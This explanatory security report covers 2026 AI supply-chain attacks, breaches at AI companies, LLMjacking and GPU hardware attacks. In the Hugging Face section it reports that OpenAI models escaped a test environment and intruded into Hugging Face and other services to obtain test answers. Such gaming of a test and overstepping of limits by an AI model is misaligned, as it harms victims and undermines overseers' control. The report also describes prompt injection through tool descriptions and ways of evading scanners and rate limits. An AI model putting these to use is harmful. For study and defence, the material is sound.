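*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a settings file containing the master key to an internal system that ran AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the keys that needed cancelling, but they never cancelled the master key.

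The agents in that system wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub, which required a GitHub token. LiteLLM had given them an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to get into the system and took the token. GitHub treats such a token as having already passed the second login step, so the attacker never had to confirm the owner's identity.

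The attacker next obtained two engineers' tokens by adding workflows to LiteLLM's private projects that copied out the projects' secrets. The attacker now had three identities and could propose a change under one name and approve it under another. The attacker tried to alter the release process this way but failed because too few people had the right to approve the change. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions.

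The one remaining safeguard had required an engineer to start each release and a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, letting one engineer start a release and any other approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, so relaxing it probably only made the attack harder to notice.

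LiteLLM version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had it frozen on PyPI by 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because the people who could remove them were asleep. By then, Socket had warned the public in *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026).

The malware again used a Python startup file. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that it copied model providers' keys from the gateway's database, along with passwords saved in browsers and the tokens of AI coding tools. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that it could also load more code from a remote server, so replacing the stolen keys might not be enough to clean an infected machine.

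After March, LiteLLM replaced its permanent PyPI password with a method that ties releases to its own build system, and began signing its container images. Those changes guarded against attackers uploading packages from outside that system. In October the build system itself produced and signed the malicious release, so a user who checked the signature would have found it valid. Martin reports that by 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this release, although someone had already tested stolen Amazon credentials. LiteLLM's list of announcements shows no further compromise up to 23 November.

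These accounts are the best available evidence of how one failure led to the next, but they cover only compromises that somebody noticed. The March malware crashed a computer, and both malicious releases went to thousands of users at once. An attacker who altered a less popular package, stole a few keys and restored the original might give nobody a reason to investigate. After March, LiteLLM and an outside company checked LiteLLM's previous 20 releases and found no signs of tampering, but projects rarely have a reason to do this until something has gone wrong.

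### Models and datasets that run code

Like other software developers, AI developers rely on build systems and package registries. They also download models and datasets from strangers, and some of these can run code.

The oldest problem is the pickle format, which lets a model file call functions when a program loads it. In 2024, the software company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. One of them opened a real connection that gave an outsider a command line on the machine that loaded it, though JFrog suspected that the model's author was a researcher.

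Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and avoid this problem. But a model with an unusual design may need its own Python code, which its publisher can include with the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs that code only if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. Many models come with instructions to turn it on, and a safe weights file then offers no protection from that code. Datasets could also include loading scripts until Hugging Face's dataset library dropped support for them in 2025. Hugging Face has disclosed a breach that involved a malicious dataset.

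Estimates of how common malicious models are in public repositories vary widely. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) monitored more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets on an internal copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,700, and nine malicious dataset scripts. Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face's files, reported in April 2025 that it had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That would be nearly 4% of models if each had its own repository.

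Most of that gap probably comes from what each study counted. Protect AI's scanner flags files that could do something dangerous, including many written for ordinary reasons, while Zhao and colleagues counted models they had judged malicious. Their figure is the better guide to the number of attacks found, but it omits any their method missed. Neither figure measures how many people loaded the files.

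Scanners regularly miss malicious files. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged. Their creators had compressed the files in an unusual way and broken the pickle data just after the malicious instructions. The scanner failed to read the files properly, but Python runs pickle instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before it reached the error.

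Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested scanners more systematically in *The Art of Hide and Seek*. They found 22 ways that five popular AI frameworks load pickle data, 19 of which existing scanners overlooked. They also identified 133 functions that an attacker could call without setting off most scanners, and even the best scanner missed 89% of these. The researchers designed their files to avoid detection, so these rates don't apply to malicious models in general, but they indicate what a careful attacker could do.

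Avoiding pickle altogether would be safer but is not always practical. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading pickle files safely, found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used the format.

### Container images and tool connectors

Many operators download LiteLLM as a container image, which already contains the gateway and everything it needs, instead of installing it from PyPI. This protected them in March, because LiteLLM's official image used fixed versions of its packages. But Cornelißen reports that in October the tags "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to malicious images for a time, so even an operator who had chosen the version labelled stable could have received malware. An operator who requests an image by its digest, a number calculated from the image's contents, gets the same files each time, even if an attacker moves the tags.

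Tool connectors such as MCP servers are a newer route for supply-chain attacks, and many developers install connectors written by strangers. In September 2025, Koi Security found that postmark-mcp, a connector that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service, had begun secretly copying every message to the connector's author. The previous 15 versions had worked normally. Postmark had nothing to do with the package. The author didn't need to steal passwords, because users had already given the connector permission to handle their email.

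A connector can also mislead the model without containing any malicious code. Each tool comes with a description of what it does, which the model reads but the user often never sees in full. In April 2025 the company Invariant Labs demonstrated that hidden instructions in such a description could make an AI assistant read private files and pass on their contents. A scanner that looks for dangerous functions wouldn't find this attack, because the description is ordinary English.

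## Breaches disclosed by AI companies

Companies that discover a break-in often publish a notice because the law requires one or because customers need to replace their keys. Hugging Face and Fireworks AI were among the companies that published notices in 2026. Both hold other organisations' models, data and keys on a large scale, and Fireworks AI runs open models for more than 10,000 customers.

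### A dataset that ran code at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face intrusion began in the company's dataset-processing pipeline. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes two ways a malicious dataset could run code on a server in this pipeline. The first was through a loader that runs code supplied with the data. This feature seems to have remained in the company's own pipeline after Hugging Face removed it from its public library.

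The second was template injection. A configuration file can contain placeholders that a program fills in when it reads the file. If the program runs any code it finds in a placeholder, whoever wrote the file can give the program commands.

The code first ran on a worker, which handles individual processing jobs. The intruder then gained access to the node, the machine running the worker. A node usually runs many containers and holds credentials for its cluster, so an intruder who controls one can do far more than interfere with a single job. This intruder collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

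Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. It found no evidence of changes to public models, public datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users run on the site. It also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. These checks mattered because a tampered copy of a popular model could have spread the attack to everyone who downloaded it. When it published the notice, the company was still investigating whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

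The notice doesn't give the date of the first entry. It was published on a Thursday and places the detection "earlier this week", so the weekend was probably 11–12 July and the intruder was probably inside for days rather than months. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed the response.

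Hugging Face could already tell that an AI agent system had carried out the attack. The system performed many thousands of actions from temporary, isolated environments and kept moving its control server between public services. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which had left a test environment to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face had suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals for the test.

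The Hugging Face case is good evidence that an agent can complete a long intrusion against a company with a working security team. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators, much as it would have after a criminal attack. No criminal group was involved, so the case reveals little about how often criminals use such agents.

OpenAI found that during the incident its models had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of a wider effect on those services.

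### The guardrail problem

Hugging Face used AI to detect and investigate the attack. A language model in its monitoring system sorts security signals so that staff don't have to search through the day's harmless ones. The system raised the alarm after linking several signals.

Investigators then gave a log of more than 17,000 events to AI agents, which built a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The company doesn't describe how staff checked the agents' conclusions, although a missed credential could let an intruder back in. This happened to the Trivy team, which didn't replace every credential after its first break-in.

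The investigators had first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety guardrails blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code and commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. This also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

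Even well-designed guardrails would have trouble avoiding this problem, because a record of an attack contains many of the same commands as a request for help carrying one out. The provider sees only the text and the account it came from, and a criminal can claim to be investigating a break-in as easily as a victim can. If the provider accepted this explanation from users it did not know, the guardrails would stop very few criminals.

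Providers can instead check defenders' identities in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the incident. Such a programme helps most if a company joins before an attack, and the company would still have to send its logs to an outsider. Hugging Face recommends that companies have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, but says it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

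A reader pointed out in the comments under the notice that this advice is harder to follow for a company without spare GPUs. Another replied that four small desktop machines would be enough to run GLM-5.2, but nobody there reported trying it in a real investigation. There is also only one well-documented case so far. Hugging Face didn't name the providers that blocked it or say whether any of them accepted part of the work, so other companies might get more help from the same models.

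### Two intrusions at Fireworks

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, the security engineer David (2026) compared the notices from Fireworks and its customers. In a limited number of customer accounts, the intruder had reached the environment variables of evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Customers had stored keys and tokens for other services in these variables. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the requests that models answer).

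That changed on 9 November. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks had hired Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The investigation found that the intruder had also obtained account and billing information. For a smaller set of accounts, the stolen data included secrets, datasets and incomplete models.

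Fireworks also disclosed a second intrusion, which came through an outside cloud provider that hosted its research machines. The provider suffered an attack on 23 October. The next day, an intruder used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised program, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks had by then been dealing with the first intrusion for 18 days, but replacing its credentials could not secure the provider's systems.

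*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the November notice, reports that Fireworks detected the second intrusion the day it happened. Fireworks had seen no successful attack on its customer-facing systems since 25 October. It had temporarily disabled some self-service functions for uploading and downloading datasets.

Fireworks hasn't published the number of customers affected. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the second intrusion involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The file count gives little idea of the harm, since one file could hold a single log entry or thousands of conversations.

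The loss of "incomplete models" is unusual, because few companies have reported that an intruder reached model weights. The phrase could mean models that customers were still training or partial copies of finished ones. Fireworks specialises in open models, whose original weights anyone can download. If the stolen models were versions of these, the valuable part was probably the customer's additional training. Losing that could be serious for the customer, but far less serious than the theft of a leading laboratory's best model.

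Fireworks says a financially motivated group carried out the first intrusion to sell access to models. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) points out that this attribution comes from the company and that outsiders have not been able to check it. It is less clear who carried out the second intrusion. Fireworks' notice refers to "the unauthorized third party", as if it were the same group, but Bloomberg reported that the company gave no information about who was responsible. Fireworks has not explained how anyone first obtained its internal credentials.

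Fireworks found no effect on its Inference service, its Training SDK or its Nexus product. None of the three keeps customer data by default, and the company found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from them. Fireworks doesn't store payment card numbers, so none were exposed.

### Notion's transcripts

The statement about prompts and answers seems to conflict with what happened at Notion, which makes note and document software. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers accessed AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular customer.

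Both statements can be true, because Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and also for classification jobs that sorted customers' AI use into categories for a feature called Insights. Such jobs need a collection of text to work on, so the transcripts probably came from stored data rather than live requests. Someone who read only that the Inference service was unaffected could easily have concluded that no conversations had leaked.

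Fireworks first notified Notion on 2 November, nine days after the second intrusion and almost four weeks after it had found the first. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there. Fireworks did not tell Notion until 6 November that the attackers might have accessed customer data. Notion then began another investigation and switched off Insights.

### Uber's driver's licences

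Uber learned of its breach much sooner. Its provider warned it on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. By 13 October, investigators had established that someone had used the provider's credentials to access personal information, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). The notice to the people affected, dated 10 November, doesn't name the provider, but the news site TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks.

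The intruder took images of driver's licences, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) dates the access to 7 October, a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials. Fireworks had begun containing the intrusion by then, but at least one credential that gave access to Uber's data still worked.

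The data was in cloud storage that Uber had created for the provider's work. Uber said its security systems raised no alarm because the intruder used valid credentials, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). Uber also said the credentials did not give access to its other systems, so limiting the provider to one storage area probably prevented a worse breach. Uber had found no misuse of the data when it issued the notice.

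### From old agent logs to a fake extension at Cursor

The longest chain of events was at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the breach to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. The attacker used the key to copy data from storage that the two companies shared, but couldn't change anything there because the key was read-only.

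The storage area contained traces, which are records of what a coding agent did during a session. Most were from 2025, and Cursor had permission to use them for training models. Cursor hadn't removed every password and key from them. A coding agent often reads settings files and runs commands, so a credential left in a file can end up in the trace.

Fewer than 0.01% of customers had keys exposed in this way. But starting from credentials in the stolen traces, the attacker got into online tools used by Cursor's staff and found archived source code, customer support messages, contact details, summaries of some conversations with agents, and credentials that users had sent to the support team.

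On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to plant malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache of copies that Cursor's extension marketplace serves as downloads. The original source, a registry called Open VSX, never contained the malware, so anyone who inspected it would have found nothing wrong. The same was true of the original source in LiteLLM's March compromise.

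*Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the extension tried to install an SSH backdoor, a hidden way to log in to a developer's computer remotely. The extension was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, much longer than either malicious LiteLLM release stayed on PyPI. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions that day. Cursor says they "potentially received" the malware, so the number of infected computers could be much lower. Cursor also warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough to clean a computer.

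Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November and blocked it. The company reports that the attacker never reached the separate system used to release its editor, or the keys used to sign releases. Access to either might have let the attacker send malware to every Cursor user as an official update. Cursor has moved its model requests away from Fireworks and restricted where its suppliers' credentials work.

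The three customers' accounts are consistent with one another, but David notes that none of the companies has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three incidents. The date of Uber's breach suggests that it resulted from the first intrusion at Fireworks. Cursor doesn't say when the attacker obtained its key, and Notion's transcripts could have leaked in either intrusion.

### Precautions at Braintrust

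Evaluation services are attractive targets because they often need customers' keys to test models. Braintrust, a startup that helps companies monitor and test their AI systems, found in May 2026 that someone had compromised one of its accounts. TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach* reports that Braintrust had identified one affected customer but asked all customers to replace the keys they stored with it.

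A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company had "confirmed a security incident" but had no evidence of a breach. The difference is small if a customer was affected, and the headline omits it. Telling customers to replace their keys was more useful than the choice of word, because having thousands of unaffected customers do so does less harm than missing one whose stolen key still works.

### How the cases compare

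| Case | How the attacker got in | Time to detection | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Malicious dataset | Probably days | Several internal clusters; four accounts on other services |
| Fireworks, first intrusion | Internal credentials | Unknown | Customers' keys, billing details, datasets and incomplete models |
| Fireworks, second intrusion | Outside cloud provider | Same day | More customer data |
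| Uber | Provider's valid credentials | Two days, through the provider's warning | 149,346 people |
| Notion | Data held by Fireworks | At least nine days, through Fireworks' warning | Fewer than 1% of workspaces |
| Cursor, stolen data | Key issued to Fireworks | Not disclosed | Traces from fewer than 0.05% of users |
| Cursor, extension | Credential found in stolen data | About 11 hours at most | Up to 5,000 users |

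Only the Hugging Face attack is known to have started with a flaw in how software handled its input. In the Fireworks cases, the attackers mostly used valid credentials, so updating a serving engine or a gateway would not have stopped them.

Uber and Notion depended on a supplier to tell them about the theft. Cursor detected unauthorised activity through its own monitoring, though it is unclear from its notice whether this was when the attacker copied the shared data or later, inside Cursor's tools. Customers are unlikely to detect an intruder on a supplier's machines, so what matters most to them is often how quickly the supplier notifies them. Fireworks warned Uber three days after finding the first intrusion. The delay was longer for Notion, possibly only because Fireworks discovered that theft later.

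The detection times are also less comparable than they look in the table. Fireworks noticed the misuse on 6 October, but the intruder could have had the credentials for an hour or for months before then. The 11 hours at Cursor run from the publication of the malicious extension to its removal. Most breach notices mix such measures, and a company that gives only the date of discovery can appear to have reacted very quickly.

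### Reading a breach notice

A breach notice is a primary source, written by people who can see the logs. They often write under legal pressure and before the investigation is over, so they have good reason to claim only what they can prove. A phrase such as "no evidence of access" may mean that investigators checked complete records and found nothing, or that the records were incomplete or not yet examined. Fireworks used the phrase about customers' datasets in October and reported the loss of some datasets in November. The October statement could have been honest, but it was a poor basis for deciding that no further action was necessary.

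The reported number of victims often rises too. Early reports put Uber's total at at least 7,870, which EconoTimes' *Uber Leaves Total Number Affected Unknown in Driver License Breach* (2026) breaks down into 1,873 people in Rhode Island, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 3,430 in South Carolina. Only these states' figures were public. Lazzaroni's *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées* (2026) reported on 14 November that a filing in Texas the day before gave the national total as 149,346. This was 19 times the early figure, although the breach hadn't grown.

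Another company can supply details missing from the victim's account. Hugging Face reported access to internal datasets, and OpenAI added that its models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI's first statement was also incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed the use of accounts on other services and said that one of the models was an internal prototype it had never meant to release.

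Criminals' announcements are usually less reliable than companies' breach notices. In June 2026, months before the Fireworks breaches, someone offered a supposedly large collection of Notion data for sale. *Security update (July '26)* (Pyykonen, 2026) reports that Notion investigated with an outside company and concluded that the material was fabricated. Notion had an interest in that conclusion, but it later disclosed the real theft of its transcripts.

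Many breaches probably never lead to a public notice. US state laws generally require one when certain personal information leaks, such as names with driver's licence numbers. A company that loses only a model provider's key or unfinished weights may have to tell no one but the customers named in its contracts. Fireworks' spokesperson, describing the company's work with affected customers, listed them as "Notion, Cursor and others".

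## Incident-response records of stolen model access

Fireworks concluded that its first intruder wanted to sell access to models. In LLMjacking cases like this one, the account holder's bill is often the first sign of the theft. Investigators can then compare the charges with the access logs, so their records, unlike scans and decoys, show how much a theft cost.

### The first cases

Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to look for AI models in victims' accounts and targeted Anthropic's Claude. Sysdig estimated that an undiscovered attack could cost a victim over $46,000 a day, though no victim had reported a bill of that size.

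Sysdig's researchers also found signs of a reverse proxy, a program that passes requests from many users to a service. Someone using a stolen account only for themselves has little need for one, so the researchers suspected that the attackers were selling access.

At first, attackers used only models the account's owner had already switched on, but later in 2024 Sysdig saw them switch on models themselves. It raised its estimate to over $100,000 a day for the newest models, such as Claude 3 Opus, according to CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate*. On 11 July 2024 Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several developers. Requests rose tenfold that month, and the number of internet addresses taking part had doubled over the first half of the year, according to Sysdig's text in the AI Incident Database. These figures cover only the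 activity Sysdig could see.

### Mandiant's cases in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, has the fullest set of cases. It covers break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated during the year. The companies affected were in finance, retail, technology and transport, and were based in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). The victims used several cloud and AI providers, so the problem isn't limited to Google's cloud.

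Most of the intruders got in with stolen or exposed cloud credentials. Some had keys to an employee's cloud account or to a service account, which is an account used by a program. Others had GitHub access tokens or session tokens, which keep a user logged in after the password check.

A group that Google calls UNC6993 used the key of a misconfigured service account to get in and give itself access to a model, then quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges (Antipov, 2026, *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*). The attackers also ran a web page inviting people to join a group of AI users. The page sent visitors to the real AI service and asked them to copy back a block of text containing their session token. The service had already checked the visitor's password and second login step before issuing the token, so the attackers needed neither.

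Another group collected companies' AI keys from public GitHub repositories, where developers sometimes publish them by accident. The group tested each key by asking a model for a single token (a small piece of text). AI providers charge by the token, so each test cost almost nothing. The victim's detection tools missed these tests, according to David (2026), in *LLMjacking*.

### From a stolen key to a running model

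The first stolen credential did not always give access to a model, so intruders searched code, logs and databases for credentials with more access. Some service accounts have permission to create temporary credentials for other accounts. Intruders used this permission to act as more powerful accounts, then copied passwords and keys from the secret manager where the victim stored them. Others used a flaw in how LiteLLM replaces old keys (CVE-2026-40217) to turn an ordinary virtual key into an administrator's key.

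In several incidents, the victim had never used the AI service that appeared on its bill. The intruders had switched on Bedrock or Google's Gemini API themselves and then run up the charges within minutes or hours. A company that doesn't use AI can therefore still be a victim of LLMjacking, but it can treat any use of a model in its account as suspicious.

Intruders can also rent GPU machines on the victim's account. Google lists this among the ways they make money, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). Google describes its dollar figures as charges for "resource consumption", so some of the charges may be for machines rather than model requests.

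*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes an attacker who used a method that Google calls "burn and rotate". The attacker created service accounts, used each one briefly and then deleted it, which got round the usage limit on each account. Meanwhile, the attacker watched the cloud provider's billing page to see how much the victim owed.

In individual incidents, charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the intruder's access.

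### Thirty hours on one stolen key

*“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine companies, including Fireworks, that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, and three more whose incidents came to light by 3 November. These companies run or support other people's AI applications, and many of them store customers' keys. One of them, Zeabur, is closing because of its incident. Wiz traced two customers' stolen keys to one of the October breaches but doesn't name the company. It also followed a stolen key from the first test to the last request.

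Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested both keys, along with keys from other organisations, in a one-minute sweep. Requests to Claude Fable 5.1 failed, but subsequent requests to the older Opus 5.5 succeeded. Over the following days, each key received between 14 and 120 requests a day. The requests on the two keys came about a minute apart, so a single program was probably checking that both still worked.

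Four days after the first test, someone used one of the keys to send a request to each of many models from different developers. A few hours later, a script looked up the account's usage limits, and the heavy traffic began 22 seconds after that. The intruder made about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, until somebody disabled the key. About 90% of the requests succeeded. Amazon's limits blocked only about 6% of them, because the key allowed requests to run in any region, which spread the load.

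The owner of the key had four days to stop the theft at little cost. But a hundred requests a day are easy to miss on a key that a supplier normally uses heavily, unless someone checks which addresses they come from.

### LLM mixers

Google found that the people who steal model access often don't sell it to users themselves. They can pass the keys to services Google calls "LLM mixers", which pool stolen access and resell it to subscribers.

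A mixer works much like an ordinary AI gateway, but it forwards its subscribers' requests using stolen keys. The provider sees a request from the victim's account. If the victim cancels the key, the mixer can switch to another without the subscriber noticing.

Running a mixer takes little programming. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) reports that Google found one actor using the open-source gateways new-api and gcli2api. Unit 42, the team that Fireworks hired, also found new-api in its own cases and connected large numbers of malicious requests to sites running the software, which is good evidence that resellers use stolen keys. In some cases, attackers added a customer's accidentally exposed credentials to such a service within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them.

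Unit 42 calls these services "transfer stations", a term that also covers resellers who don't use stolen keys. Okta, which provides login systems, found sellers who used free credits instead. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a service called Poison Claude that collected $100 bonus credits from Amazon and had nearly 900 active users. Another seller claimed to use the credits that AI companies give to startups. A low price therefore doesn't prove that a service uses a paying customer's key, although someone still pays for the access.

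Stolen access also comes from infostealers, malware that copies passwords and session tokens from infected computers. Criminals sell bundles of this data on forums, according to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*. Kirk's team examined one such collection, from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. It contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies, but only dozens of valid API keys. Some of the tokens were for general Google, Microsoft and Amazon logins, so probably far fewer gave access to a paid model.

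Unit 42 warns that subscribers also take risks, because a reseller can send their requests to a weaker model than the one they paid for, or search the requests for sensitive data. The reseller could use any password in a prompt to attack another victim.

### What one theft cost

Jet Night, a mixer in Google's case, sold an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while Duggan gives $100 to $250 as the usual price of a legitimate equivalent. An attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, and Jet Night's use of the stolen access cost the victim nearly $1 million.

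| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 500,000 ÷ 8 | At least 62,500 |
| Victim's cost per request | $1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 | At most $2 |
| Requests that one month's subscription would pay for | $60 ÷ $2 | At least 30 |
| Monthly subscriptions needed to pay the bill | $1,000,000 ÷ $60 | About 16,700 |

Two dollars is a lot for one request, though a coding agent that sends a long conversation each time could reach it. The true average was probably lower, because the bill may cover more than those eight hours. If nearly $1 million in charges had built up in one day, Google would probably have reported that as its daily figure instead of "exceeding $100,000".

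Even at 10 cents a request, a $60 monthly subscription would cover only 600 requests, which a developer with a coding agent could use up in a few days. This is consistent with Google's belief that Jet Night relies on stolen keys to make a profit. A seller who pays nothing for the requests keeps almost all of the $60 as profit, however much the subscriber uses.

The victim's bill is therefore a poor measure of the criminals' income. Jet Night would have needed about 16,700 subscribers for a month to take in as much as the victim lost. With 1,000, for example, it would have earned $60,000.

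### Why the trade has grown

Unit 42 and Okta both blame the high price of the best models for the thefts. Kirk found discounts of 70–90% on stolen access, and the marketplace in Operation Bizarre Bazaar advertised 40–60%, so buyers clearly want cheaper access. But these discounts don't show that rising prices caused more thefts. Some of the growth may have come from more companies having a key worth stealing.

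Another explanation is that stolen model access pays better than cryptomining. Sysdig has called LLMjacking "the new cryptomining", and Google expects criminals to prioritise it over mining. Google's evidence is that victims' charges rise much faster than they do with mining, but the Jet Night case shows that a victim's costs can differ greatly from a seller's income. Criminals can also do both. The intruder in Microsoft's LiteLLM case looked for model providers' keys and prepared the machine for mining.

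Demand from people whom the providers block is better documented. American AI companies don't offer their leading models in China, but Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants openly advertise and sell access to them for yuan. 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, describes what seems to be the same building and says access sells for about 10% of the official price. Both draw on reporting by the news site The Information, so they are not independent evidence. Feldman writes that the resellers send requests through accounts registered abroad. A reseller can open such an account without stealing anything, so it is unclear how much of this demand is met with stolen keys.

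The research firm SemiAnalysis has a more specific explanation. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) argue that Anthropic's efforts to prevent distillation (training one model on another's answers) have made smaller cloud companies and model-hosting services into targets.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, describes how Chinese AI laboratories used Claude through resellers with large networks of fraudulent accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Anthropic responded by building systems to detect distillation in its traffic and tightening its checks on some accounts, including those for startups and education. If fraudulent accounts became harder to open, resellers would have had a reason to look for genuine customers' keys, many of which are stored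 by hosting companies.

Two of the companies on Wiz's list, OpenCode and CommandCode, blamed their incidents on attempted distillation. Read and McCarthy also think distillation increases demand for stolen access. These statements are weak evidence of the motive, however, because a company that has lost its customers' keys may struggle to find out what the final buyers did with the answers.

In a September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of sending requests through transfer stations, among other routes. Unit 42 found that some transfer stations used stolen keys, so distillers could have used stolen access, perhaps without knowing it. But the advisory's summary also lists routes that don't require stolen keys, including cloud providers and subscriptions bought in bulk.

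None of this shows that Anthropic's measures caused the shift. Sysdig had recorded stolen access to Claude, and signs of its resale, almost two years before Anthropic described them. Wiz's case also looks more like ordinary resale, because the intruder tested open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Kimi, which a laboratory could download for free but a reseller would want to sell access to. A rise in the share of resellers' traffic that came through stolen keys after Anthropic tightened its checks would be better evidence. For now, SemiAnalysis's explanation is plausible but has the least evidence of the four.

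### Victims who don't appear in the records

Mandiant and Unit 42 investigate thefts that a customer has noticed and will pay to have examined. Customers are more likely to notice a theft and pay for an investigation when the bill is large. A company that normally spends millions on AI might never notice an extra few thousand dollars, and a small business might cancel the key and pay the bill without hiring an investigator. Duggan points out that Google doesn't give the number of incidents or victims, so its figures can't be treated as averages or used to estimate what share of organisations have had model access stolen.

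Some reported losses are smaller. Kirk mentions a software architect who received a $25,000 bill, and Duggan mentions a non-profit AI evaluator whose stolen key cost about $600,000 over three weeks. Kirk also describes a loss of nearly $1 million in wording close to Unit 42's, so both are probably describing the same case. Google's victim could be the same too, so adding the figures from Kirk, Unit 42 and Google might count one theft three times.

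The published charges may also differ from what victims paid, since a provider can reduce or cancel a bill. Unit 42 writes that victims have very little chance of getting their money back, and that the cost could bankrupt a smaller business. Model and cloud providers can best judge how common LLMjacking is, because they can compare the hijacked accounts they find with all their other accounts.

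## Laboratory attacks on GPUs and shared servers

Most intruders in the recorded cases used stolen keys, unprotected servers or flawed software. Researchers have attacked the hardware that AI models run on and the barriers between customers who share it. The researchers chose the machines, the settings and usually the victim, so their results can't show how often criminals try such attacks.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

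A GPU holds a model's weights in memory chips. Each bit is an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. To read anything, the memory has to open a whole row, which slightly drains the cells in the rows next to it. Regular refreshes normally restore the charge in time. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same rows so often between refreshes that a bit in a neighbouring row flips. The program doesn't need permission to use the row it alters.

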